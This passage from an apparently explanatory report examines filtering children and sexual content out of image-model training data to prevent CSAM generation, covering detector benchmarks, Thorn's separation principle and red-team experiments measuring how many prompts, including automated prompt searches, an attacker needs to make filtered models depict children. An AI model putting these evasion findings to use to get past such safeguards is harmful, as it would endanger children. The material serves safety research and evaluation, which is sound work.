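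The filter didn't fully work either. Creţu and colleagues cite two later studies in which Stable Diffusion 2.x models still generated sexually explicit images. One likely reason is imperfect detection. If a web-scale dataset held 100 million sexual images, the 4% miss rate of LAION's early classifier would leave four million of them in the training data. Another likely reason is that "sexual" has no clear boundary. Developers have to decide which images to remove, and a model can learn something about the human body even from lingerie advertisements, beach photographs and classical nudes.

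Some users were also unconcerned because they expected others to put the missing content back. Creative Bloq quotes one who told people not to panic, because somebody would soon release a version that could make nude pictures of celebrities. Whether the filter made this any harder depends on how easily fine-tuning could restore what was removed, but nobody involved assumed that the model's weights would stay as released.

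**Children.** The Open Model Initiative chose to exclude images of children. Three companies that make or host image-generation tools (Invoke, Civitai and Comfy Org) founded it in 2024 to build image models under fully open licences. Its organisers told prospective users that they would generally avoid any depiction of children in the training data but did not intend to make the model incapable of sexual content. They also planned to leave out artists' names and the likenesses of people who had not consented.

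This plan suited a community that had disliked Stable Diffusion 2.0. But the organisers also promised a model designed to be easy to fine-tune, and said individual users would be responsible for whatever they added. Relying on leaving children out of the training data as the safeguard is risky when the base model can produce adult sexual images and is easy to retrain.

The Open Model Initiative's plan never got a public test. When the initiative joined the Linux Foundation in August 2024, it promised an early version of the model by the end of that year (Linux Foundation, 2024). In June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed six datasets but no finished text-to-image model. The only model listed was SVQVAE, whose name suggests a kind of autoencoder, which would be one component of an image generator. Zhipeng Huang, who chairs the initiative's technical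 steering committee, describes a second phase devoted to faster training methods, published training recipes and benchmarks. He praises ethical data curation in general terms but does not mention leaving children out of the data.

**Sexual content and children.** There seems to be no well-documented example of a developer removing both. A model must be able to depict both to generate abuse imagery, so if one filter lets too much through, the other may still be enough. Two filters would also give the developer two chances to catch each abuse image, since such an image shows both a child and sexual conduct. If one filter missed 10% of these images, the other missed 5%, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.5% would get past both. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because a dark or blurry picture is hard for any detector. The developer would also have to accept the losses and complaints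 that come with each removal.

Removing images of children has less of an advantage over removing sexual content than it may seem. Creţu and colleagues chose to study child filtering because "person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous concept than "sexually explicit conduct". The definition is clear because everyone has a date of birth, but a detector has to estimate age from the image alone, and a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look the same.

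Removing sexual content also makes a model less useful for creating fake nudes of adults or "nudifying" a child's photograph, and removing children does little against either. But a model trained without children can still make lawful sexual images of adults, which many users of open models evidently want. A developer therefore has good reason to remove sexual content if it cares only about preventing CSAM, and to remove children if it also wants to keep those users.

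### What Thorn's separation principle asks for

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, asks developers to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data for images, video and audio, which is a little different from asking them to remove children. In the detailed version, someone training an open-source model should make "best efforts" to keep depictions of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and to avoid training the model on both.

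The rule is against training a model on both images of children and sexual content, so a developer can comply by excluding either one. Stability AI's approach in 2022 would satisfy it by excluding pornography, with no need to filter out children. The Open Model Initiative's plan would satisfy it by excluding images of children instead. A company could also train two models, one on each kind of data.

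For models built to make people look younger in pictures or video, Thorn tells developers to leave adult sexual content out of the training data. Removing images of children instead would be a weak safeguard, since the user could start from a sexual image of an adult.

Several features make the principle looser than its short form suggests:

- Thorn marks the detailed recommendation as relevant to open organisations only. Its more general principle, which covers closed models too, says only that developers should "address the risk" of having both kinds of content in the data.
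- "Best efforts" sets no minimum detection rate. A developer with a poor detector could follow the recommendation and still leave in many children.
- Thorn defines adult sexual content as material that is pornographic or mainly depicts explicit sexual acts. Ordinary nudity in art or medicine can therefore stay alongside pictures of children.

The last of these is probably a deliberate compromise. Thorn notes that the meaning of "pornographic" depends on context, and that careless moderation can discriminate against already marginalised groups. It also concedes that cleaning a dataset too aggressively could make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

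Later versions are shorter and sound stricter. In a 2025 checklist, Thorn tells developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material across images, video and audio. Stability AI promises the same separation in its training datasets in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. Both omit the phrase "best efforts" but give no way to measure success.

Thorn rates the expected impact of separation as "significant", its label for a game-changing measure, and says it makes models harder both to misuse directly and to fine-tune for abuse. As background, it cites the experiments of Okawa and colleagues and a similar study of language models. Those experiments support the idea that a model can combine concepts it saw separately, but they don't show that separating children from sexual content makes a large model much harder to abuse. Okawa and colleagues expressly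 advise against that kind of inference.

At least one company has tried separation in practice. Metaphysic, which makes photorealistic AI video for film studios, told Thorn that it uses its own detectors to separate sexual content from depictions of children. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) gives Metaphysic's figure of about 95% accuracy for detecting sexual content and says the company's age-estimation tools generally did worse. Thorn didn't check these claims. Metaphysic also had advantages that a developer working with billions of scraped images lacks. Its footage came directly from studios that had obtained the consent of the people shown, and human moderators reviewed every item.

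### Imitation thresholds, and why a filter may not need to be perfect

There is some evidence that a model needs far more than one photograph to learn what a child looks like, so a filter for web data could miss some and still be useful. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures for a given combination of size, colour and shape from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colour from about ten large blue circles, but learned to change shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They concluded that a filter may work without being perfect if it reduces the number of sensitive images below the critical point.

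Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a point in real text-to-image models. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, they define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images from which a model can produce a recognisable version of a concept. They estimate it at 200 to 700 images, depending on the model and on whether the concept is a person's face or an artistic style.

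The direct way to find the threshold for a concept would be to train many copies of a model, each on a different number of images of that concept. The preprint *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates that this would cost around $10 million for a single concept, so the researchers instead compared many concepts within existing models. They assembled two sets of 400 people (celebrities and politicians) and two sets of 400 artistic styles, chosen so that some were rare in the training data and others common. They estimated how many training images showed each person or style, generated 1,000 images of each, and used software to score how closely the results resembled the real person or style. They then sorted the concepts from rarest to most common and looked for the first point where the scores jumped.

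For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was 527 and 369. Thresholds for artistic styles were lower, in one case only 112 images. When 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, their ratings matched the software's placement of each celebrity above or below the threshold 82.5% of the time.

The method makes strong assumptions. It treats celebrities as interchangeable, using a person with 300 training images to estimate how well the model would have imitated a more famous person if it had seen only 300 images of them. It also assumes that the model learns equally from every image, which the team's results contradict. One woman had 706 training images, well above the threshold, but only six showed her alone, and the model imitated her poorly. Images are also difficult to count. The actress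 Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a good likeness from just 172 images, until the team found another 12,177 under an older spelling of her name.

The threshold can serve as a rough target for child filtering. Suppose a model needs 700 images to learn to depict a child. In a dataset like CC3M, about 7% of the 2.27 million images, or roughly 160,000, show a child. A filter would have to catch about 99.6% of them to leave fewer than 700. The English part of LAION-5B is a thousand times larger. If 7% of its images also showed a child, there would be 160 million of them, and the filter could miss no more than one in about 230,000. Even if only 1% did, it could miss no more than one in 33,000. Imperfect filtering is therefore much more likely to work on a small, carefully chosen dataset than on a web-scale one.

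The threshold for "child" could be well above or below 700, because Verma and colleagues studied named people and styles, and "child" is a much broader category. One reason to expect a low threshold is that a model trained on images of millions of adults can already depict faces, hands and skin, and may need only a few examples to learn how children differ. Another is that it may also learn some of those differences from photographs of young-looking adults.

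The children that a detector misses are likely to be the hard cases, such as a small figure at the back of a crowd or a face turned away. The case of the woman who appeared almost entirely in group photographs suggests that a model learns less from pictures like these. Many will also have captions that don't mention a child, so the model is less likely to connect the picture with the word. Missing 1,000 images of this kind may do less harm than missing 1,000 captioned portraits, so the number of missed images is only a rough guide to what the model will learn.

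## Detecting children in billions of images

To keep images of children out of a web-scale dataset, a developer needs software that can check billions of images for anyone under 18. Two measures of how well the software works are its detection rate, which is the share of images showing a child that it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of images without a child that it flags.

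### What counts as a child

Both numbers depend on which pictures the testers count as showing a child. Most older test sets for age estimation contain only photographs with a visible face, and some sort people into age bands such as 15 to 20, which mix minors with adults. To fill this gap, Kireev and colleagues labelled their 10,000 CC3M images of people. The two annotators judged by appearance and chose "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in the picture was under 18. They included drawings, statues and partly visible bodies.

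Under these rules, a 17-year-old who looks 22 counts as an adult, although they are legally a minor. This is reasonable for testing a training-data filter, since an image model learns from what people look like.

The annotators disagreed for two reasons. Sometimes one of them had overlooked a child in the background, which was easy to correct. In other cases they had different opinions about someone's age, and 63 of these disputes remained after they had talked them over. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98. This score measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

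κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With 63 disputes in 10,000 images, p_o is 0.9937 and p_e is about 0.72, which gives a score of 0.98. The score therefore seems to describe agreement after discussion, and two people working alone would agree less often. The researchers left the disputed images out of their tests. This makes every detector look slightly better than it is, because people close to 18 are among the hardest cases.

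### Detectors that examine the picture

The usual approach is to use software that finds every face in an image and estimates its age. The image counts as showing a child if the youngest estimate is below 18, and as showing no child if the software finds no face. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, found no face in 15.5% of the CC3M images that showed a child, so no choice of age cutoff could raise its detection rate above 84.5%. Some of these children were facing away from the camera or very small, and others were drawings. Its age estimates were also wrong for many of the faces it found, and at a cutoff of 18 it detected at most 64.1% of the images with children.

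Some age estimators also use the body, which should help when a child's face is hidden. Creţu and colleagues compared versions of one such system, MiVOLO, with and without body input on their 2,000 labelled LAION-Face images. Both versions detected 59.1% of the images with children. However, LAION-Face is a poor test of whether body input helps with hidden faces, because every image in it was selected for having a face.

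A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. A developer can ask it whether the picture contains a child and treat "yes" as a detection. The child's face doesn't have to be visible, since clothes, toys or a classroom may be enough. In Creţu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, detected 87.9% of the CC3M images that contained children, far more than Rekognition did.

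Context can also mislead these models. In tests by Caetano and colleagues, LLaVA flagged a woman holding two dolls and a crowd with no children, and it missed teenagers who looked grown-up. The wording of the question also affects the results. When Creţu and colleagues added a definition of "child" to the question, LLaVA's detection rate fell from 87.9% to 84.2%, but its false positive rate also fell, from 10.9% to 7.7%.

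Caetano and colleagues found a much larger effect in a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral. It caught about 87% of the images with children when the question was simple, about 40% when they told it to ignore drawings, and about 15% when they also told it to ignore hidden faces. Over the same changes, the share of images without children that it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% to 62%. A developer therefore has to test the exact combination of model and question on labelled images before running it on a whole dataset.

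### Detectors that read the caption

The detector that needs the least computation searches captions for words that refer to children. Creţu and colleagues tried three lists, with 556, 211 and 2 terms. The shortest, "child" and "children", matched the captions of 10.6% of the CC3M images with children and 5.5% of those in LAION-Face. With the longest list, whole-word matching found 46.0% and 32.5%. Searching for the terms inside longer words finds a few more images of children but produces many accidental matches, such as "brat" in "celebration".

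A language model can also use indirect clues in captions. Kireev and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 whether each caption referred to a child. This identified 45.9% of the CC3M images with children. Creţu and colleagues asked the same model whether the image was more likely than not to contain a child, which raised the rate to 58.6%. Asking it to explain its reasoning barely changed the rate on CC3M (58.8%) but raised it from 57.0% to 67.5% on LAION-Face.

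The model still missed some obvious cases, including a caption about high school students standing by a locker. It also wrongly flagged a caption about a baby bump and another about a loft with twin beds. But the method's main limitation is that many images of children have captions with no hint of a child.

Kireev and colleagues expected caption-based methods to do worse on noisier datasets than on CC3M, whose makers cleaned up the captions. Keyword matching did worse on LAION-Face, as expected, but DeepSeek-V3 did better. This may be because the makers of CC3M replaced names with general words such as "actor" and removed dates, taking out clues that a language model could use.

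### Why captions help

Captions add to what a picture-based detector finds because the two methods miss different children. A caption might mention a toddler whose face is hidden, or omit a child who is visible in the picture. Kireev and colleagues combined Rekognition, which analyzes the picture, with DeepSeek-V3, which reads the caption, and flagged an image if either did. Of the images with children, 34.7% were flagged by both detectors, 29.4% by Rekognition alone, and 11.2% by DeepSeek-V3 alone, for a total of 75.3%.

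Both detectors missed the remaining 24.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed only about 19% (0.541 × 0.359). Some pictures are therefore hard for both, such as a photograph of a distant child with a caption that describes only the scenery.

Creţu and colleagues also included the caption in LLaVA's prompt, which raised the model's detection rate from 87.9% to 89.8% on CC3M and from 80.2% to 85.7% on LAION-Face.

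### The benchmark results

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods of detecting children for a paper presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They used Kireev and colleagues' CC3M images and their own LAION-Face images. The table gives the method with the highest detection rate for each kind of input, and the method they used to filter LAION-Face, which needs less computation.

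| Images | Input and detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Time per image | Fee per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 s | $0.000043 |
| CC3M | Picture: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 0.16 s | none |
| CC3M | Both: LLaVA + keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.17 s | none |
| LAION-Face | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 7.0 s | $0.000045 |
| LAION-Face | Picture: Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 0.52 s | $0.001 |
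| LAION-Face | Both: Rekognition + DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 7.5 s | $0.001045 |
| LAION-Face | Both, cheaper: LLaVA + keywords | 87.3% | 18.1% | 0.14 s | none |

LLaVA has no fee because developers can run it themselves, but it needs a graphics processor (GPU) with about 17 gigabytes of memory.

The LAION-Face rates are less certain because only 237 of the test images showed a child. The best method detected 92.4% of them, missing 18, and sampling error alone could move that rate by more than three percentage points either way. The CC3M rate is based on 1,675 images with children and should be accurate to about one point. LLaVA's makers had trained it on part of CC3M, including 1,983 of the test images, which may have affected the results. When Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those images, the detection rates changed by no more than two or three points.

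### Why one team found 75.3% and another 99.0%

Caetano and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.0%, while the best rate Kireev and colleagues report is 75.3%. The two teams used different detectors and tested them on very different images.

Kireev and colleagues drew their images at random from those that showed people, and they counted drawings and children whose faces were hidden. Caetano and colleagues searched captions for words related to subjects such as childhood, family and school, then picked 701 images of identifiable children by hand. For their best result, they told the model to ignore drawings and children whose faces were not visible. They also tested 72 combinations of model and question on the same images and reported the best score. Choosing the best one probably raised the reported score only slightly, because most of the combinations scored above 95%.

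Creţu and colleagues also tested a LLaVA model, similar to the one behind the 99.0%, on Kireev and colleagues' images. Prompted with a simple question, it caught 90.0%. Replacing the face-and-caption detector with a vision-language model therefore accounts for roughly 15 of the 24 points between the two results. Most of the rest probably comes from the easier pictures.

The 99.0% came with a false positive rate of 24.4%, but that rate would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Caetano and colleagues deliberately included childless pictures that resembled pictures of children. When they ran the same detector on all 272,245 images in #PraCegoVer, it flagged only 15.4% of them, including any that did show children, so its false positive rate on that dataset must be below 24.4%.

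In a test on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, the same detector caught only 71.7% of the images with children. That figure is hard to interpret because the labels were poor. Some pictures labelled "girl" showed adult women, so the detector's correct decisions to ignore them were counted as misses, and some children were labelled "man" or "woman". Other pictures showed teenagers, whom people also find hard to classify. The true rate is probably higher, but the result shows how much a detector's score can depend on the test images.

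### How many children remain

A few per cent of a very large number is still a large number. In CC3M, 41.9% of the 2,267,817 available images show people, and 16.9% of those show a child. The best detector misses 6.1% of the images with children, so the number it leaves in is:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

Creţu and colleagues treat this as a minimum.

About 4.1 million of the 34.3 million images in LAION-Face (11.9%) showed a child. The cheaper detector misses 12.7% of these, which leaves about 519,000 in the dataset. The best detector would still have left around 310,000.

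The last row of this table applies CC3M's 7% to a dataset of two billion images:

| Dataset | Images with a child | Share missed | Children left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (2.27 million images) | 161,000 | 6.1% | 9,800 |
| LAION-Face (34.3 million) | 4.1 million | 12.7% | 519,000 |
| Two billion images, if 7% show a child | 140 million | 6.1% | 8.5 million |

Even if only 1% of the two billion images showed a child, 1.2 million of those would remain after filtering. If 7% did, a detector that caught 99% of them would leave 1.4 million. Verma and colleagues found that a model needs a few hundred images to imitate a particular person or style, far fewer than would remain in either case. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Creţu, in Koltermann 2026) concludes that current detectors are not accurate enough to filter large datasets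 comprehensively.

### Missed children and wrongly removed images

A developer can catch more children by making the detector less strict about what it flags, but the number of false alarms soon grows much faster than the number of children found. Kireev and colleagues showed this by raising Rekognition's age cutoff on the CC3M images:

- At a cutoff of 18, it caught 64.1% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others.
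- To catch 74.9%, it had to wrongly flag about 28%.
- To catch 84.5%, its maximum, it had to wrongly flag 72.1%.

Keyword matching also increases false positives. LLaVA with the caption detected 89.8% of the images with children, at a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding the longest keyword list, including matches inside other words, raised the detection rate to 93.9% and the false positive rate to 35.0%. In the test set, this flagged about 70 more images with children and about 1,800 more without, or 26 false positives for each additional image with children.

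Many of these false positives come from accidental matches inside longer words. With a different language model inside LLaVA, matching only whole words gave a detection rate of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. Allowing matches inside words raised the detection rate to 94.0% but more than doubled the false positive rate, to 32.4%.

Creţu and colleagues used LLaVA with the broadest keyword matching to filter both datasets. This removed 27.2% of CC3M, or about 617,000 images. An estimated 151,000 of these showed a child, so roughly three in four were false alarms. These totals imply a false positive rate of about 22% across CC3M, compared with the benchmark's 35.0%, which applies only to images with people. At the same rate, a developer with two billion images would lose around 410 million that show no children, which may make the model worse.

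The value of a stricter filter depends on what the model would learn from the images of children that the filter misses. If 8.5 million missed images are as harmful as 11 million, a developer gains little by deleting hundreds of millions of harmless images to reach the lower number. If the number has to be close to zero, no setting that either team tested comes near it.

### Time and money

People could label images more accurately than these detectors, but Creţu and colleagues labelled only 2,000 LAION-Face images by hand because of the cost. They estimated that labelling all 34.3 million with Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days. The time appears to be a mistake, since 7.5 seconds per image comes to about 2,980 days. That is still eight years if the services process one image at a time, and DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send requests. The team instead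 used LLaVA with keywords, which took nine days on eight powerful GPUs.

For two billion images, LLaVA with keywords would need about 94,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on a thousand GPUs. A large company could afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a small one. According to Creţu and colleagues, training the original Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, so finding the children could take as much computing as training the model. Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $2.1 million at the prices in the table, before any volume discount.

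A lighter detector would use less energy but be less accurate. Caetano and colleagues tried an age estimator that used about an eighteenth of the energy of their best vision-language model. It caught 85.8% of the images with children, and its reported balanced accuracy of 77.3% implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the rest. A developer could also run a fast person detector first and send only images with people to the vision-language model. In CC3M, this would cut the vision-language model's workload by more than half, but images of children in which the person detector found no one would stay in the dataset.

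### Detectors published in 2026

Newer vision-language models estimate age better than most specialised software, but they still mistake many minors for adults. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 34 models on 1,100 pictures from eight face datasets. The vision-language models had an average error of 5.65 years, compared with 9.88 for the specialised models. At the 18-year threshold, vision-language models misclassified 16% to 29% of minors as adults, while most specialised models misclassified 39% to 100%. The main exception was MiVOLO, a specialised model that misclassified 21.2%.

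Judging from the published percentages, only about 104 of the pictures showed minors, so the differences among the better models may be due to chance. The vision-language models mistook at most 3.5% of adults for minors, so a developer could raise the age cutoff above 18 to catch more teenagers, though this would also remove more young adults. Ren and colleagues estimate that commercial vision-language models cost $200 to $1,000 per million images, or $400,000 to $2 million for two billion.

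Vision-language models also make a mistake that older age estimators don't. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld et al., 2026) found that the models sometimes recognise a famous person and give that person's current age instead of estimating the age shown in the picture. One model put Will Smith at about 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. A training-data filter could therefore miss a childhood photograph of someone who is now a famous adult, although the paper didn't test this specifically. The models also seem to mistake some unknown people for celebrities.

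Telling the models to ignore who the person was did not help. Imgrund and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture, to make them more like those for unfamiliar people. This cut the average error by 10.8% across their tests. But even the most accurate model they adjusted was wrong by about five years on a dataset of non-celebrities, enough to mistake a 15-year-old for an adult. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers can't use it on closed-weight models.

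*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a child detector for video cameras. On 26.8 hours of film, it picked out 122% more possible children than the previous version. The films had no labels, so this doesn't show how many detections were correct or how many children it missed. During a 17-day trial in Zimbabwe, one small device handled 38.7 million frames from six cameras, which suggests that detection can run on little computing power. The trial had no record of the children's true ages.

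None of these three studies tested its detectors on captioned web images, so Creţu and colleagues' 94% still appears to be the best rate measured on the kind of data that image models train on. Vision-language models much stronger than LLaVA now exist and might well exceed that rate. Kireev and colleagues have published their labels and links to the images, so developers can test whether their own detectors do better on the same images.

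## What models trained on filtered data can still generate

After filtering, about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues trained new models on the filtered datasets. These models could still depict a child, though less reliably than models trained on the full datasets, and the children looked several years older.

### The security game

Since one failed prompt is poor evidence that a model is safe, Creţu and colleagues measure how often an attacker succeeds, using an idea from cryptography. Cryptographers often define security as a game, and consider a system insecure if an attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. One round of this game has four steps:

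1. The attacker changes the model, for example by fine-tuning it, or leaves it as it is.
2. The attacker picks a prompt and some random starting noise.
3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image shows what the attacker wanted. If it does, the attacker wins.

An attacker who leaves the model unchanged relies on prompts alone, as most customers of a closed-weight model have to.

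The attacker's goal can be any image that counts as CSAM, or something more specific, such as a photorealistic image, a child of a certain age or the likeness of a particular child. Each extra condition makes the goal harder to achieve, so a filter might stop an attacker with a specific goal but not one who would accept any CSAM.

A tester can estimate how many prompts a given attacker would need to make a model generate the images that filtering was meant to prevent. It would be better to show that no prompt works, but nobody can try every combination of prompt and noise, and the theory of these models isn't advanced enough for a proof.

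### From success rate to query count

Suppose each prompt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n prompts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The query count is the smallest n that brings this to 95%:

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

A query count of 12 corresponds to a success rate of about 22%, because at that rate the chance of failing 12 times in a row is 0.78^12, or about 5%. When the success rate r is small, the query count n is about 3/r, so a query count of one million corresponds to a success rate of about three in a million.

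The right query count depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Creţu and colleagues suggest that developers choose a long period, such as 20 years, and check whether the attack would take at least that long. If generating and judging an image takes five seconds, one GPU could make about 126 million attempts in 20 years. A million attempts would take 58 days on one GPU and less than a day on a hundred.

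Creţu and colleagues warn against assuming that these attackers are only as patient as ordinary users. Offenders already break the law, may share the cost of computing, and may see days of waiting as less risky than obtaining images of real abuse. It is therefore hard to say how many queries an attack must require for a model to be safe, although some numbers are clearly far too low.

### How the experiment worked

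Generating CSAM to test a model would be illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a proxy, with the glasses standing in for sexually explicit conduct. They argue that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child. They counted any eyewear as glasses, including sunglasses and goggles.

For each dataset, the team trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered version. Both models used the Stable Diffusion 1.x design and started from the same initial parameters. The team also kept the training method, data order and random noise the same, so that differences in the results would come from the filter. They trained only the denoising network from scratch and used a ready-made text encoder, whose training data had not gone through the filter.

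These models were small. Each took about five days to train on four GPUs, or roughly 480 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the compute used to train the original Stable Diffusion. Creţu and colleagues considered this enough because the models only had to produce recognisable children.

Two simulated attackers used the model without changing it. One used plain prompting, entering 900 ordinary descriptions of a child wearing glasses, with variations in wording, age and style. The other used automated prompt search, in which a program repeatedly revised its prompt based on earlier results.

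The team recruited 1,135 adults online as judges and paid them $12 an hour. Each person saw 12 images, all from the same model and attack, so that they wouldn't judge one model's output against another's. They rated their confidence that each image showed a child wearing glasses from −3 (very confident that it did not) to 3 (very confident that it did). Each image got about five ratings. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or more as a success and estimated r as the share of all ratings that were successes.

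### How many prompts an attacker needed

The success rates in this table follow from the query counts and the formula above. The ages are averages over the images that raters thought showed a child wearing glasses.

| Dataset | Model and attack | Query count | Success rate | Mean perceived age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Unfiltered, plain prompting | about 2 | 78–95% | 7.6 |
| CC3M | Filtered, plain prompting | 12 | 22–24% | 15.0 |
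| CC3M | Filtered, automated search | 9 | 28–31% | 14.6 |
| LAION-Face | Unfiltered, plain prompting | probably similar to CC3M | – | 7.4 |
| LAION-Face | Filtered, plain prompting | 9 | 28–31% | 15.4 |
| LAION-Face | Filtered, automated search | 7 | 35–39% | 13.9 |

The baseline of about two prompts is inferred from Koltermann's report that filtering added up to ten prompts. The LAION-Face baseline is probably similar, because raters were about equally confident in the images from the two unfiltered models.

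Filtering reduced the success rate on CC3M by roughly three-quarters under plain prompting. Adjusted for image quality and style, raters' confidence fell by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 points on LAION-Face, on a scale from −3 to 3. But an attacker can make up for a lower success rate by trying again, and 12 attempts at five seconds each take one minute.

The figure of 12 is also an average over 900 descriptions, some of which presumably worked better than others. A user who kept to the ones that worked would need fewer attempts.

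The query counts of 9 and 7 for automated search understate how many images an attacker would have to generate. They count only the final image from each search, which is the one the raters saw, but each search generated about 200 images. If a service counted every image, automated search would be slower than plain prompting, though it would save the attacker effort. Software had labelled every final image as showing a child wearing glasses, but fewer than four in ten human ratings agreed. Relying on the software alone would have made the filter look much weaker.

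The exact query counts are uncertain, but not by nearly enough to turn a count of 12 into one of a million. Raters judged 900 images from each filtered model under plain prompting, which puts the CC3M count at roughly 11 to 14. They judged only 100 from each automated search, so the CC3M count of 9 could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14. The team also appears to have trained only one model on each dataset filtered in this way, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

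### Why the children looked older

Under plain prompting, the average perceived age in images that counted as successes rose from about 7.5 to about 15. Adjusted for style and quality, the increase was 7.9 years on CC3M and 7.3 years on LAION-Face. With automated search, it was about 6.5 years on both.

These averages probably understate how much the filter changed the models. They leave out every image in which the rater saw an adult, and the age of a "child" cannot go above 17, so an average of 15 is close to the maximum. The filtered models seem to have drawn mostly adults when prompted for children, and the images rated as showing a child were those in which the person happened to look youngest. Some were still convincing. One image from the filtered CC3M model had a median rating of 3, the most confident answer on the scale.

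The filter still failed legally, because a 15-year-old is a child, but the shift may matter in practice. Research on photographs of real abuse has found that offenders differ in the ages they look for, and some US states punish offences involving younger children more severely. A filter that made it hard to depict young children would prevent some of the worst images, even if it did little to protect teenagers.

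A separate query count for young children would show how large this benefit is. Creţu and colleagues don't report one, although the game allows the attacker's goal to include an age. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the successful images from the filtered CC3M model looked under ten years old, the success rate for that goal would be about 2.2%, and the attacker would need about 135 prompts. That many prompts would be a real obstacle on a service that bans accounts for suspicious requests, but would take only about 11 minutes on a private computer.

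Some of the successes also looked less like photographs. On LAION-Face, when the prompt asked for a realistic picture, the odds that a rater saw a doll or an artwork were about 2.6 times as high with the filtered model as with the unfiltered one. This makes the output less useful to offenders who want photorealism, but others may prefer images that look fictional because they expect less legal risk.

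### What the raters' disagreement implies

Raters often gave very different ages for the same picture. Creţu and colleagues published the lowest and highest estimates for seven example prompts, each of which they ran on all the models with the same starting noise. Seven prompts and two datasets give 14 images from unfiltered models and 14 from filtered ones:

| Age estimates | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
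|---|---|---|
| All under 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Some under 18, some 18 or over | 2 | 6 |
| All 18 or over | 0 | 7 |

Age estimates for one image from a filtered model ranged from 11 to 27. The team chose these examples to illustrate the age shift, so the proportions may not hold for all the images. Still, the examples suggest that many of the filtered models' "successes" were ambiguous pictures that only some people took for children.

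This affects how to interpret the query count. A success rate of 22% could mean that everyone saw a child in 22% of the images, or that 22% of people saw a child in every image. The truth lies between the two. An easily satisfied attacker might therefore need only a few prompts, while one who insists on an unmistakable child might need many more than 12. The researchers counted an image if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child, which favoured the attacker.

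Creţu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to say in absolute terms whether a model can produce CSAM, because a person who doesn't exist has no date of birth and people disagree about how old such a person looks. They propose instead aiming to stop the model from producing images that offenders would find useful. This goal is more practical, but it requires knowing what offenders look for. They suggest learning this by studying the generated images in seized collections.

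### Whether the missed images are to blame

The experiment doesn't establish how the filtered models learned about children, because the team did not train a model on a dataset with no children in it. The models may have learned from images that the detector missed, but they might also have learned from young-looking adults, with help from the unfiltered text encoder. If so, a perfect detector would help less than one might hope.

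Evidence on what models can generate when no examples remain is limited and mixed. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. They tried the character's name and 20 descriptions, each repeated five times, and never got a picture of it. OpenAI's researchers likewise got no people from a version of GLIDE that they had trained without images of people.

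After a hundred failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 3% by the formula for the query count, so the true query count could be as low as 100. To support a claim that the count is a million, testers would have to generate and check about a million images without a success.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same text-to-image model on datasets containing from 0% to 9.6% unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. They generated 10,000 images with each trained model, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and used software to judge the results.

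When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were unsafe. With no unsafe images in the training data, the figure was still 16.6%. For prompts that sought unsafe content, the rates were 29.2% and 18.3%. Removing every unsafe training image therefore raised the number of these prompts needed for a 95% chance of generating at least one unsafe image from 9 to 15.

Friedrich and colleagues checked whether unsafe images that the filter had missed could explain this. They built a stricter dataset by keeping only images that all four classifiers labeled safe, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. They concluded that the model was probably combining individually safe parts into unsafe images.

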